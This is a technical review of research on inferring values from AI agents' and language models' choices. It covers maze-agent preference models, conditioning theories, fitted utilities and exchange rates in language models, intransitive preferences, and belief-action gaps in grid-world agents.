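| Model | Numbers fitted | Loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0 | 0.3679 |
| Predicted from the last training goal only | 57 | 0.2041 |
| Predicted from training, features learned separately | 12 | 0.1765 |
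| The same, plus products of features | 67 | 0.1605 |
| Predicted from training, ignoring the order of goals | 57 | 0.1534 |
| Predicted from training, main model | 57 | 0.1513 |
| Ten feature weights fitted to each agent's choices | 2,980 | 0.1247 |
| 24 object scores fitted to each agent's choices | 7,152 | 0.0921 |

The last two rows show most directly how much worse the weighted sum fits than separate object scores. Scoring each object separately instead of guessing reduces the loss by 0.276, and ten feature weights achieve 88% of that reduction. For these agents, the linear value assumption is a good approximation, but not exact.

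Even with separate scores, a loss of 0.0921 remains, nearly three times the loss that the weighted sum adds. Some of it is due to chance, and the rest arises because no fixed set of values makes the Boltzmann rule fit exactly. Agents getting stuck or touching objects by accident could contribute.

The separate scores have an unfair advantage, because they use 24 numbers per agent instead of ten, and extra numbers always improve the fit to the data used to choose them. A rough calculation suggests that this isn't the main reason they fit better. Only nine of the ten weights are independent, because adding 1 to every colour weight and subtracting 1 from every shape weight changes nothing, so the separate scores have 15 extra numbers. Each agent provides 552 observations, two for each pair. If the errors left by the feature weights had no pattern, 15 extra numbers would remove about 3% of the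 loss, but they remove 26%. A better check would be to fit both models on some pairs and compare them on the others. Brown and Young did this for the separate scores but not for the feature weights.

The main model does well considering that it predicts an agent's choices from its training goals alone. When Brown and Young left out a quarter of the training histories and predicted them from the rest, the loss rose only to 0.1532. Fitting weights to each agent's own choices does better, but some of that gap may be impossible to close using training information alone. If two seeds produce different preferences after the same training, a method that uses only the training can't predict both correctly.

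The main model and the version that ignores the order of the goals perform about equally well when fitted to all the agents. The gap is larger when Brown and Young fit them only to agents with one training goal and then predict the agents with two. In that test, the loss is 0.1851 for the main model and 0.2018 for the version that ignores order.

The version with products of features can represent interactions, but its loss was higher than the main model's (0.1605 versus 0.1513). This isn't a fair test of interactions because, to limit the number of constants, Brown and Young assumed in this version that training on one feature doesn't affect the others. The linear model with the same restriction had a loss of 0.1765, so adding products helped, and it also helped on training histories left out of the fit. Nobody has tested products in a model where training on one feature can affect the others,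 which would need a table with 2,145 entries instead of 55.

The products may help simply because they capture agents that generalise less from the object they trained on, which has little to do with complex goals. Each colour-and-shape product belongs to just one object. When an agent trains on a red cross, the product of red and cross takes some of the credit that would otherwise go to red and to cross separately. If all three weights start at zero and grow at the same rate, a blue cross ends up worth a third as much as a red cross, compared with half as much without the product.

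No agent in the experiment needed a non-additive goal. Each stage of training had a single goal object, so an agent that valued red things and crosses separately could do as well as one that valued only red crosses. Brown and Young list goals with "more complex, non-compositional structure" as a limitation of their model and did not test any.

### A test borrowed from conditioning

Psychologists have long debated a similar question about conditioning, in which an animal learns that a signal, such as a tone, predicts an outcome, such as food. In Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner's theory of 1972, each signal has its own strength, and the strengths of signals that appear together add up. Theories of this kind are called elemental. After each trial, the strength of every signal present changes by

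learning rate × (outcome − total strength of the signals present),

where the outcome is 1 if food arrives and 0 if it doesn't. The projection formula has a similar form, with 1/τ as the outcome and V(g) as the total strength. Brown and Young note the resemblance, which includes an effect called blocking. Once a rat has learned that one signal predicts a shock, it learns little about a second signal that appears alongside the first. Similarly, agents that had trained on a red diamond learned less about crosses when they later trained on a red cross.

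Elemental theories have trouble with negative patterning, in which signal A or signal B alone predicts food, but the two together predict no food. *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* gives the elemental prediction as Vab = Va + Vb, so the pair should get the strongest response. Yet people and animals can learn this task. Rescorla and Wagner solved this by adding an extra signal that is present only when A and B appear together. Strengths of 1 for A, 1 for B and −2 for the extra signal then give the right answers, just as the product feature does for "exactly one of the two".

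John Pearce's 1987 configural theory gives a strength to each whole pattern of signals. An animal's response to a pattern is the sum of the strengths of all the patterns it has met, each multiplied by its similarity to the current one. This similarity function is a kernel in the sense used earlier. Pearce calculates the similarity of two patterns by taking the fraction of each pattern's features that also appear in the other, then multiplying the two fractions. A red cross and a blue cross share one of their two features, so their similarity is ½ × ½ = ¼.

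In *Super and deepened-extinction in human predictive learning*, Brudan, Eisenbarth and Glautier (2025) compared these theories using data from 174 students who predicted how an imaginary creature would react to various foods. They used a Boltzmann rule to turn strengths into choices. One group learned that foods A and B each usually caused a certain reaction, then saw the two together cause none. According to the elemental theory, A should have lost much of its strength. But when A later appeared alone on a new background, this group predicted the old reaction much more often than students who had seen A alone cause no reaction.

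Configural theories can explain this result, because the students could have learned about the pair without changing their beliefs about A much. Adding signals for pairs to Rescorla and Wagner's model raised the average log-probability of a student's 179 predictions by 2.5 to 4, depending on the group, and Pearce's model fitted better still.

A biconditional task would make a good test for the maze agents. *SSCC TD*, a paper about a computer model of conditioning, describes the general form, in which the cue pairs AB and CD predict the outcome but AC and BD do not. In the maze, agents would earn a reward for red crosses and blue rings, but not for red rings or blue crosses. As with the "exactly one of the two" rule, no weights on colour and shape could separate the rewarded objects from the others.

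Pearce's theory can represent this goal with a strength of 4/3 for each rewarded object and −2/3 for each unrewarded one. A red cross is then worth 4/3 − ¼ × 2/3 − ¼ × 2/3 = 1, and a red ring is worth −2/3 + ¼ × 4/3 + ¼ × 4/3 = 0. If objects that share one feature had a similarity of ½ instead of ¼, all four objects would have the same value whatever the two strengths were. Brown and Young's K has the same limitation, because it adds up similarities feature by feature.

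Each training maze could contain one rewarded and one unrewarded object. A control group of agents would see the same four objects but earn a reward for either cross and for neither ring, which a weighted sum can represent. The researchers would train several seeds on each task, then fit feature weights and separate scores to some of the choices and compare them on the rest. Suppose an agent trained on the biconditional task picks the red cross over the red ring 90% of the time, and the blue ring over the blue cross 90% of the time. By the four-option test, the best a weighted sum can do is predict 50% for both, with a loss of 0.37 on these pairs. Separate scores could fit them almost perfectly. If the weighted sum fitted the control group well, its failure on the biconditional task would come from the goal and not from training with four objects.

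Agents might fail to learn the task, and that would be hard to interpret. *REFRESH*, a model of how people judge similarity, reproduces the result of an experiment in which people learned biconditional tasks faster with features they tend to perceive as a whole than with features they easily tell apart. People can usually tell colour and shape apart easily, but a network that starts from pixels may divide the picture differently, so the researchers should try several pairs of features before concluding that it can't learn interactions.

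The biconditional task would show whether agents can learn a non-additive goal, but it might not show whether an extra signal or Pearce's similarity rule describes them better, because both can represent the goal. Learning speed could help distinguish them. Adding a third signal to every pattern in a negative patterning task makes the patterns more alike. Pearce's theory predicts that this addition makes the task harder, while Rescorla and Wagner's predicts that it makes the task easier. Pigeons found it harder in a 1993 experiment by Pearce and Redhead, but in a related task, rabbits behaved more as Rescorla and Wagner's theory predicts. Researchers could run the maze version by adding the same mark to every object.

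The mazes would be less useful for testing whether agents add the values of features or average them. *Affect-congruent attention modulates generalized reward expectations* reports that people valued new combinations of cues more like the average of the parts than the sum, as configural models predict. But every object in the mazes has exactly one colour and one shape, so the average is always half the sum, and doubling the weights in an averaging model gives the same values as adding.

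Brown and Young may be able to run part of the test without training any new agents. Under Pearce's theory, an agent trained only on a red cross worth 1 will value a blue cross and a red ring at ¼ each and a blue ring at 0. The red cross and the blue ring then add up to 1, while the other two objects add up to ½, so the theory predicts that the agent will fail the four-option test even though its goal was a single object. Brown and Young already have separate scores for all four objects, so they could check whether an agent values the object it trained on more than that object's colour and shape would suggest.

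## Language models: fitted utilities and what the models do

Brown and Young had to run their agents through many mazes to find out which objects the agents preferred. A researcher can instead ask a language model to choose between descriptions of two outcomes. Thousands of these choices are enough to fit a value for each outcome, but they don't show whether those values guide anything else the model does.

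### Choosing between a horse and a kayak

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, put together 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked about each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. A model that always answers "A" therefore chooses each outcome half the time and appears indifferent.

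They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model, which uses normal noise instead of the Gumbel noise behind the Boltzmann rule. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x), their term for value, and its own noise with standard deviation σ(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ(x)² + σ(y)²]),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. Suppose a horse has an average utility of 1 and a kayak 0. If both standard deviations are 1, the language model picks the horse 76% of the time. If the kayak's is 3, it does so only 62% of the time.

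The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and asking about all of them would take too many questions. The researchers started with a random selection and kept adding pairs that looked close in utility and whose outcomes had come up in few questions so far. They used no features and gave each outcome its own numbers, like Brown and Young's separate object scores, so a poor fit would be evidence against the choice rule, not a weighted sum of features.

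The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger language models. Larger models' preferences were also firmer and more consistent. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Tossing a coin for every pair would produce cycles in 25% of triples.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as language models grow. Part of this trend could come from models becoming more decisive, even if the preferences they already had were perfectly consistent. A model with no preference between most pairs of options, or one that always answers "A", will produce many cycles and many near-ties that no utilities can predict, and both can become rarer as models grow more decisive.

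The researchers also tested whether the fitted utilities had more structure than a ranking. One test used gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its outcomes. Another test used 20 small scenarios in which either of two starting situations could lead to either of two endings, with different probabilities. The utilities of larger models were closer to those of an agent that values the starting situations only for where they lead. The fit was much worse when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, for example by having hard work reduce the chance of a promotion. In the last test, the models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

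The paper's best-known results are exchange rates between lives. The researchers modelled the utility of saving N people from a country as a·ln(N) + b, fitting a and b separately for each country. From these curves, they calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

A ratio like this depends heavily on a, which measures how strongly the language model's choices depend on the number of people. If a is 1 for both countries, a tenfold exchange rate requires a difference of 2.3 in b. If a is 0.1, a difference of 0.23 is enough. A language model whose choices depend little on the number of people can therefore have an extreme exchange rate because of a slight preference between countries.

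A single exchange rate between two countries also requires that country and number do not interact in the utility. If both countries have the same a, utility is the sum of one part for the country and another for the number, and the rate is the same at every scale. If a is 2 for Japan and 1 for the United States, the rate changes with the number of lives. For example, if one Japanese life is worth ten American lives, ten Japanese lives are worth a thousand American lives, so the rate rises from ten to a hundred.

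### When one ranking is not enough

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tests whether any single set of scores could explain a language model's choices, using a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, a model that picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, must pick A over C at least as often as the larger of those two percentages.

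Every model with one score per option and independent, identically distributed noise implies this condition, whatever the noise distribution. In such a model, the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores, and it never falls as that difference grows. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A has the highest score and C the lowest. The difference between A and C is at least as large as the other two differences, so A must beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C. The condition is much weaker than the Boltzmann rule. In the earlier example, where A beats B and B beats C, each 73% of the time, the condition allows A to beat C 73% of the time or more, while the Boltzmann rule requires 88%.

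Chawla and colleagues gave seven open-weight language models four tasks with 50 items each. Two tasks asked for a judgement on which of two jokes was funnier or which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice. The other two had correct answers and asked which of two cities was larger or which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The researchers asked about every pair in both orders, using four versions of the prompt.

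Observed percentages will sometimes violate the condition by chance, so the researchers needed to know how many violations to expect. They calculated each item's average win rate, then fitted the best non-decreasing curve relating the gap between two items' win rates to the probability that one beats the other. Probabilities from this curve satisfy the condition exactly. The researchers simulated 1,000 sets of choices from the curve and measured the average shortfall over all triples of items, counting a triple as zero if it met the condition.

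The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case, and they remained significantly larger when the researchers analysed each prompt and order separately. In these separate analyses, the typical excess was about 3 percentage points per triple, with a range of 0.02 to 9 points. The curve is an approximation, since the same gap in average win rate can correspond to different gaps in score at different points on the scale. This could matter for the smallest excesses but probably not for the largest.

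These results are compatible with the accurate predictions that Mazeika and colleagues reported. Suppose a language model picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 60% of the time. The ranking A, B, C predicts the more frequent choice in all three pairs, so its accuracy is 100%. But the 60% violates strong stochastic transitivity, which requires at least 90% for A over C, and is far below the 99% that the Boltzmann rule predicts.

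The test also doesn't rule out the exact model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because they gave each outcome its own amount of noise. Suppose a horse has an average utility of 1.1 with a standard deviation of 3, a kayak has an average of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and $10 has an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The kayak beats the $10 92% of the time and the horse beats the kayak 51% of the time, but the horse beats the $10 only 64% of the time. The model can't produce an actual cycle, though, because the outcome with the higher average utility always wins more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues found a cycle in the choices of GPT-OSS 20B, which would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

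They suggest that a language model draws on several rankings, each internally consistent. Suppose it answers each time from one of three rankings, chosen at random: A > B > C, B > C > A, or C > A > B. It then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each two thirds of the time. This is the voting paradox that Condorcet described in 1785.

Their model mixes up to five rankings. Each has its own Boltzmann scores and probability of choosing at random instead. To test it, they left out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the choice within each. In most cases the mixture did at least as well as a single ranking. The gains were largest for the half-lives and the moral dilemmas, and small or absent for the cities and the jokes.

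The next table gives the effective number of rankings and the excess shortfall for six combinations of language model and task. The effective number of rankings is lower when one ranking dominates.

| Language model and task | Effective number of rankings | Excess shortfall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, moral dilemmas | 4.9 | 7.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B, moral dilemmas | 1.9 | 8.6 |
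| Gemma 4 31B, moral dilemmas | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B, half-lives | 1.0 | 7.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B, cities | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, cities | 1.1 | 0.02 |

In the third and fourth rows, the fitted mixture has only one ranking, yet violations are well above chance, so several rankings can't explain them. Similarity between options may be part of the explanation. Suppose a language model always chooses saving 60 Kenyans over saving 59, but picks about evenly between saving 59 Kenyans and saving 60 Ethiopians. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires it to choose the 60 Kenyans over the 60 Ethiopians every time, but it may well still choose about evenly. One ranking can produce this pattern if the noise for the two Kenyan options is correlated, as in nested logit. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't distinguish correlated noise from several rankings.

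The factual tasks show that a ranking does not always represent a set of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B puts Denver, the 19th-largest American city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which is a persistent confusion about Denver rather than a disagreement about values. The moral rankings are sometimes easier to interpret. In human answers to the same dilemmas, the main ranking favours children and pregnant women and accounts for 59% of choices, while another, which accounts for 26%, favours doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B has only one ranking, which resembles the main human one, while Gemma 3 12B has two that resemble neither.

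### Preferences without effort

A fitted utility would matter more if it predicted behaviour outside the questionnaire. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They first repeated the utility fits on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, with four fits per model: lives saved grouped by religion, by nationality and by animal species, and political policies. All 28 fits passed the researchers' threshold of 85% accuracy on held-out pairs, averaging 94%.

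Some of these predictions are easy because the outcomes differ in how many people are saved. In the religion fits, every language model's three highest-ranked outcomes saved 1,000 people and its three lowest-ranked saved one. Accuracy averaged 99% for religions and 92% for policies, which have no such numbers. But a language model that prefers saving 1,000 people to saving one should have a strong reason to care which happens.

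The language models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese passages. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. In each pair of prompts, one outcome came from the top third of the language model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three other language models, which were not told the outcomes, compared the two entries.

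Across 8,400 pairs, the judges preferred the entry written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, excluding ties (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of language model and task showed a significant advantage. The researchers also varied the prompt in other ways to check that the judges could detect a difference in quality.

| Difference between the two prompts | Win rate of the first |
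|---|---|
| Urges maximum effort, or doesn't | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator, or "skilled" | 61.2% |
| High-ranked outcome, or low-ranked | 51.2% |
| High-ranked outcome, or funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% |
| Harmful outcome, or no outcome | 40.5% |

Asking the language models for more effort improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations, which rules out the explanation that they were already doing their best for both outcomes. Larger differences in utility didn't reliably produce larger differences in quality, and letting the language models reason before writing essays didn't help either. A small effect remains possible, because judges declared ties in more than half of the comparisons and the confidence interval extends to 53.6%.

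Zhou and Ackerman infer that the fitted preferences are not desires in the human sense. Alternatively, the language models may not have believed in the sponsor. They responded to harmful outcomes, so they hadn't ignored that part of the prompt. But the researchers chose harms that developers probably train language models to avoid, and a model can have a trained reaction to certain words without believing that the harm will happen. A language model might also care about an outcome without connecting it to essay quality, because nothing in its training rewarded that connection.

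An observer could describe the result as a β close to zero for effort and a high β for stated choices. This would fit the data, but values inferred from one kind of choice then couldn't be used to predict the other, which defeats the purpose of inferring them. The gap varies with the behaviour. In Mazeika and colleagues' study, answers to the museum question often matched the fitted utilities, though naming a painting is still a stated choice. Zhou and Ackerman also describe a study by Slama and colleagues (2026), in which preferences predicted language models' refusals and their advice about donations, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Fitted utilities seem to predict what a language model will recommend better than how hard it will work. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most advanced language models because of the cost.

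### What "linear" means when the network supplies the features

An observer can infer values from moves instead of questionnaires. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* does this with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a 9-by-9 grid drawn in text. The paper uses the Boltzmann model described earlier, in which values are linear in the network's activations.

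Linearity restricted the model of the woman walking home, because minutes, climb and traffic each had to contribute separately. A language model's activations come from a non-linear computation, and some of them may already combine features, as the product of coffee and milk does. A value that is linear in activations can therefore be non-additive in the features a person would recognise.

The number of activations weakens the restriction further. Each state in the grid has 8,640 activations, but there are only 142 possible states. If no state's list of activations is a weighted sum of the others, the weights can be chosen to match any values for the 142 states. The linear value assumption then rules out nothing, as when every road segment in a city has its own weight. A penalty on large weights restores some restriction. The real test is whether the weights predict moves from states left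 out of the fit, but it is fairly lenient here because those moves often lead to states whose values other moves have already helped to fit.

On such states, the model predicted 45% of the moves the agent made after reasoning and 29% of the moves it made when forced to answer at once. Random guessing among the four directions would predict 25%. To test whether the activations caused the low accuracy, the paper repeated the fit in a grid of four rooms, replacing the agent's moves with those of a program that finds shortest paths. Accuracy rose from 45% to 96%. The activations can therefore support a sensible set of values, and the difficulty is in explaining the agent's actual moves with one value per state.

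Equally short routes could account for some of the difference. An agent that picks at random between two equally good moves is unpredictable but not irrational, while the program's labels always name one of them. But the values fitted to the agent's moves ranked a shortest-path move first only 37% of the time, compared with 99% for the values fitted to the program's labels.

Mazeika and colleagues fitted a similar linear model to their questionnaire data. It predicts an outcome's average utility and noise from the language model's activations when it reads a description of that outcome. In larger language models, this worked almost as well as fitting those two numbers separately for each outcome. This suggests that the activations contain information about what the language model will choose, but it doesn't show that the language model computes a utility and uses it to choose.

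The same distinction matters for beliefs. The grid paper trains separate classifiers to read from the activations where the agent thinks it is and whether it has the key. It then calculates the belief-action gap, which is the expected value the agent loses by not taking the best move given those beliefs. Suppose the agent gives an 80% probability to being at one corner and 20% to another. Going left is worth 2 at the first corner and 0 at the second, and going right is worth 1 at either. Left is worth 1.6 on average, so an agent that goes right has a gap of 0.6. Knowing its position would be worth another 0.2, because the agent could then go right at the second corner.

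Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 after it, although the agent's position became harder to read from its activations. The classifier's best guess was within one step of the true position 96% of the time before reasoning and 61% afterwards. The paper concludes that reasoning makes actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise. Some of the fall may come from the method, since the values were fitted to the same moves used to measure the gap. The model predicts moves better after reasoning, and a move it predicts well tends to have a small gap.

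Further experiments changed the agent's reasoning or activations directly. Adding a sentence to the reasoning that endorsed the agent's second choice made it prefer that move in every case where it had been less than 70% confident in the move it eventually made, and in 62.5% of cases where it had been at least 95% confident. Pushing the activations in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, no more than pushing them in a random direction. The same activations predicted quite accurately how decided the agent was. In three other cases, the agent chose a move but then correctly answered that a wall blocked it.

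### Mistakes that make sense on the agent's own map

A driver who avoids an open bridge because she thinks it is closed may still be pursuing her goal sensibly. Bellot and colleagues showed how little an observer can predict without knowing such beliefs. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to read an agent's beliefs from its network and judge its moves in light of them.

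They also tested gpt-oss-20b as an agent that saw the whole grid and had to reach a goal. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and from no walls to a full maze. The agent made fewer optimal moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but reflecting or rotating a grid made no significant difference. This suggests that its moves depended on the task rather than on an incidental preference for going right or up.

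The researchers trained a small neural network to reconstruct the grid from the agent's activations, one square at a time. It classified roughly 70% of squares correctly and was better at finding the approximate positions of the agent and the goal than walls. A linear classifier got only 39% right in one comparison, so much of the information about the map is in a non-linear form in these activations, which *The belief-action gap in language model agents* uses for a linear value.

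At each step, Arghal and colleagues worked out the optimal moves on the real grid and on the reconstructed one. On average, 82.5% of the moves taken were optimal on the reconstructed grid. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 58% were optimal on the reconstructed one. That share ranged from 88% on grids with few walls to 37% in full mazes. The researchers attribute these mistakes to an inaccurate picture of the grid, which would make them failures of belief rather than goal pursuit.

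Some mistakes would look sensible on almost any map, though. If there are no walls and the goal is up and to the right, two of the four moves are optimal, so about half of all mistakes would be optimal on a map with the goal in a random place. In a maze, usually only one move is optimal, so about a quarter of mistakes would be optimal on a random map. The observed 88% and 37% are both higher than these chance rates, but by less than it first appears.

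The real grid also predicted the agent's moves with about 87% accuracy, slightly better than the reconstructed one, so the reconstruction can't be an exact picture of what the agent acted on. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it loses information by choosing one position each for the agent and the goal when the activations indicate a blurred region. Considering several candidate positions made more of the moves look optimal, but some improvement was inevitable because each additional candidate gives a move another chance to count as optimal.

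They also tested whether the agent pursued anything besides the goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of its attempts. It made few mistakes in this setting, but 75% of them took it towards the key. On grids with two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key 67% of the time. An agent that ignored keys would presumably take each path about half the time.

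Keys and doors interact, because a key matters only when there is a door, just as milk matters only with coffee. The agent usually ignored the key when there was no door, as it should, but a weaker attraction to keys remained. Arghal and colleagues suspect that this attraction comes from the language model's training text, where keys in games usually mean progress.
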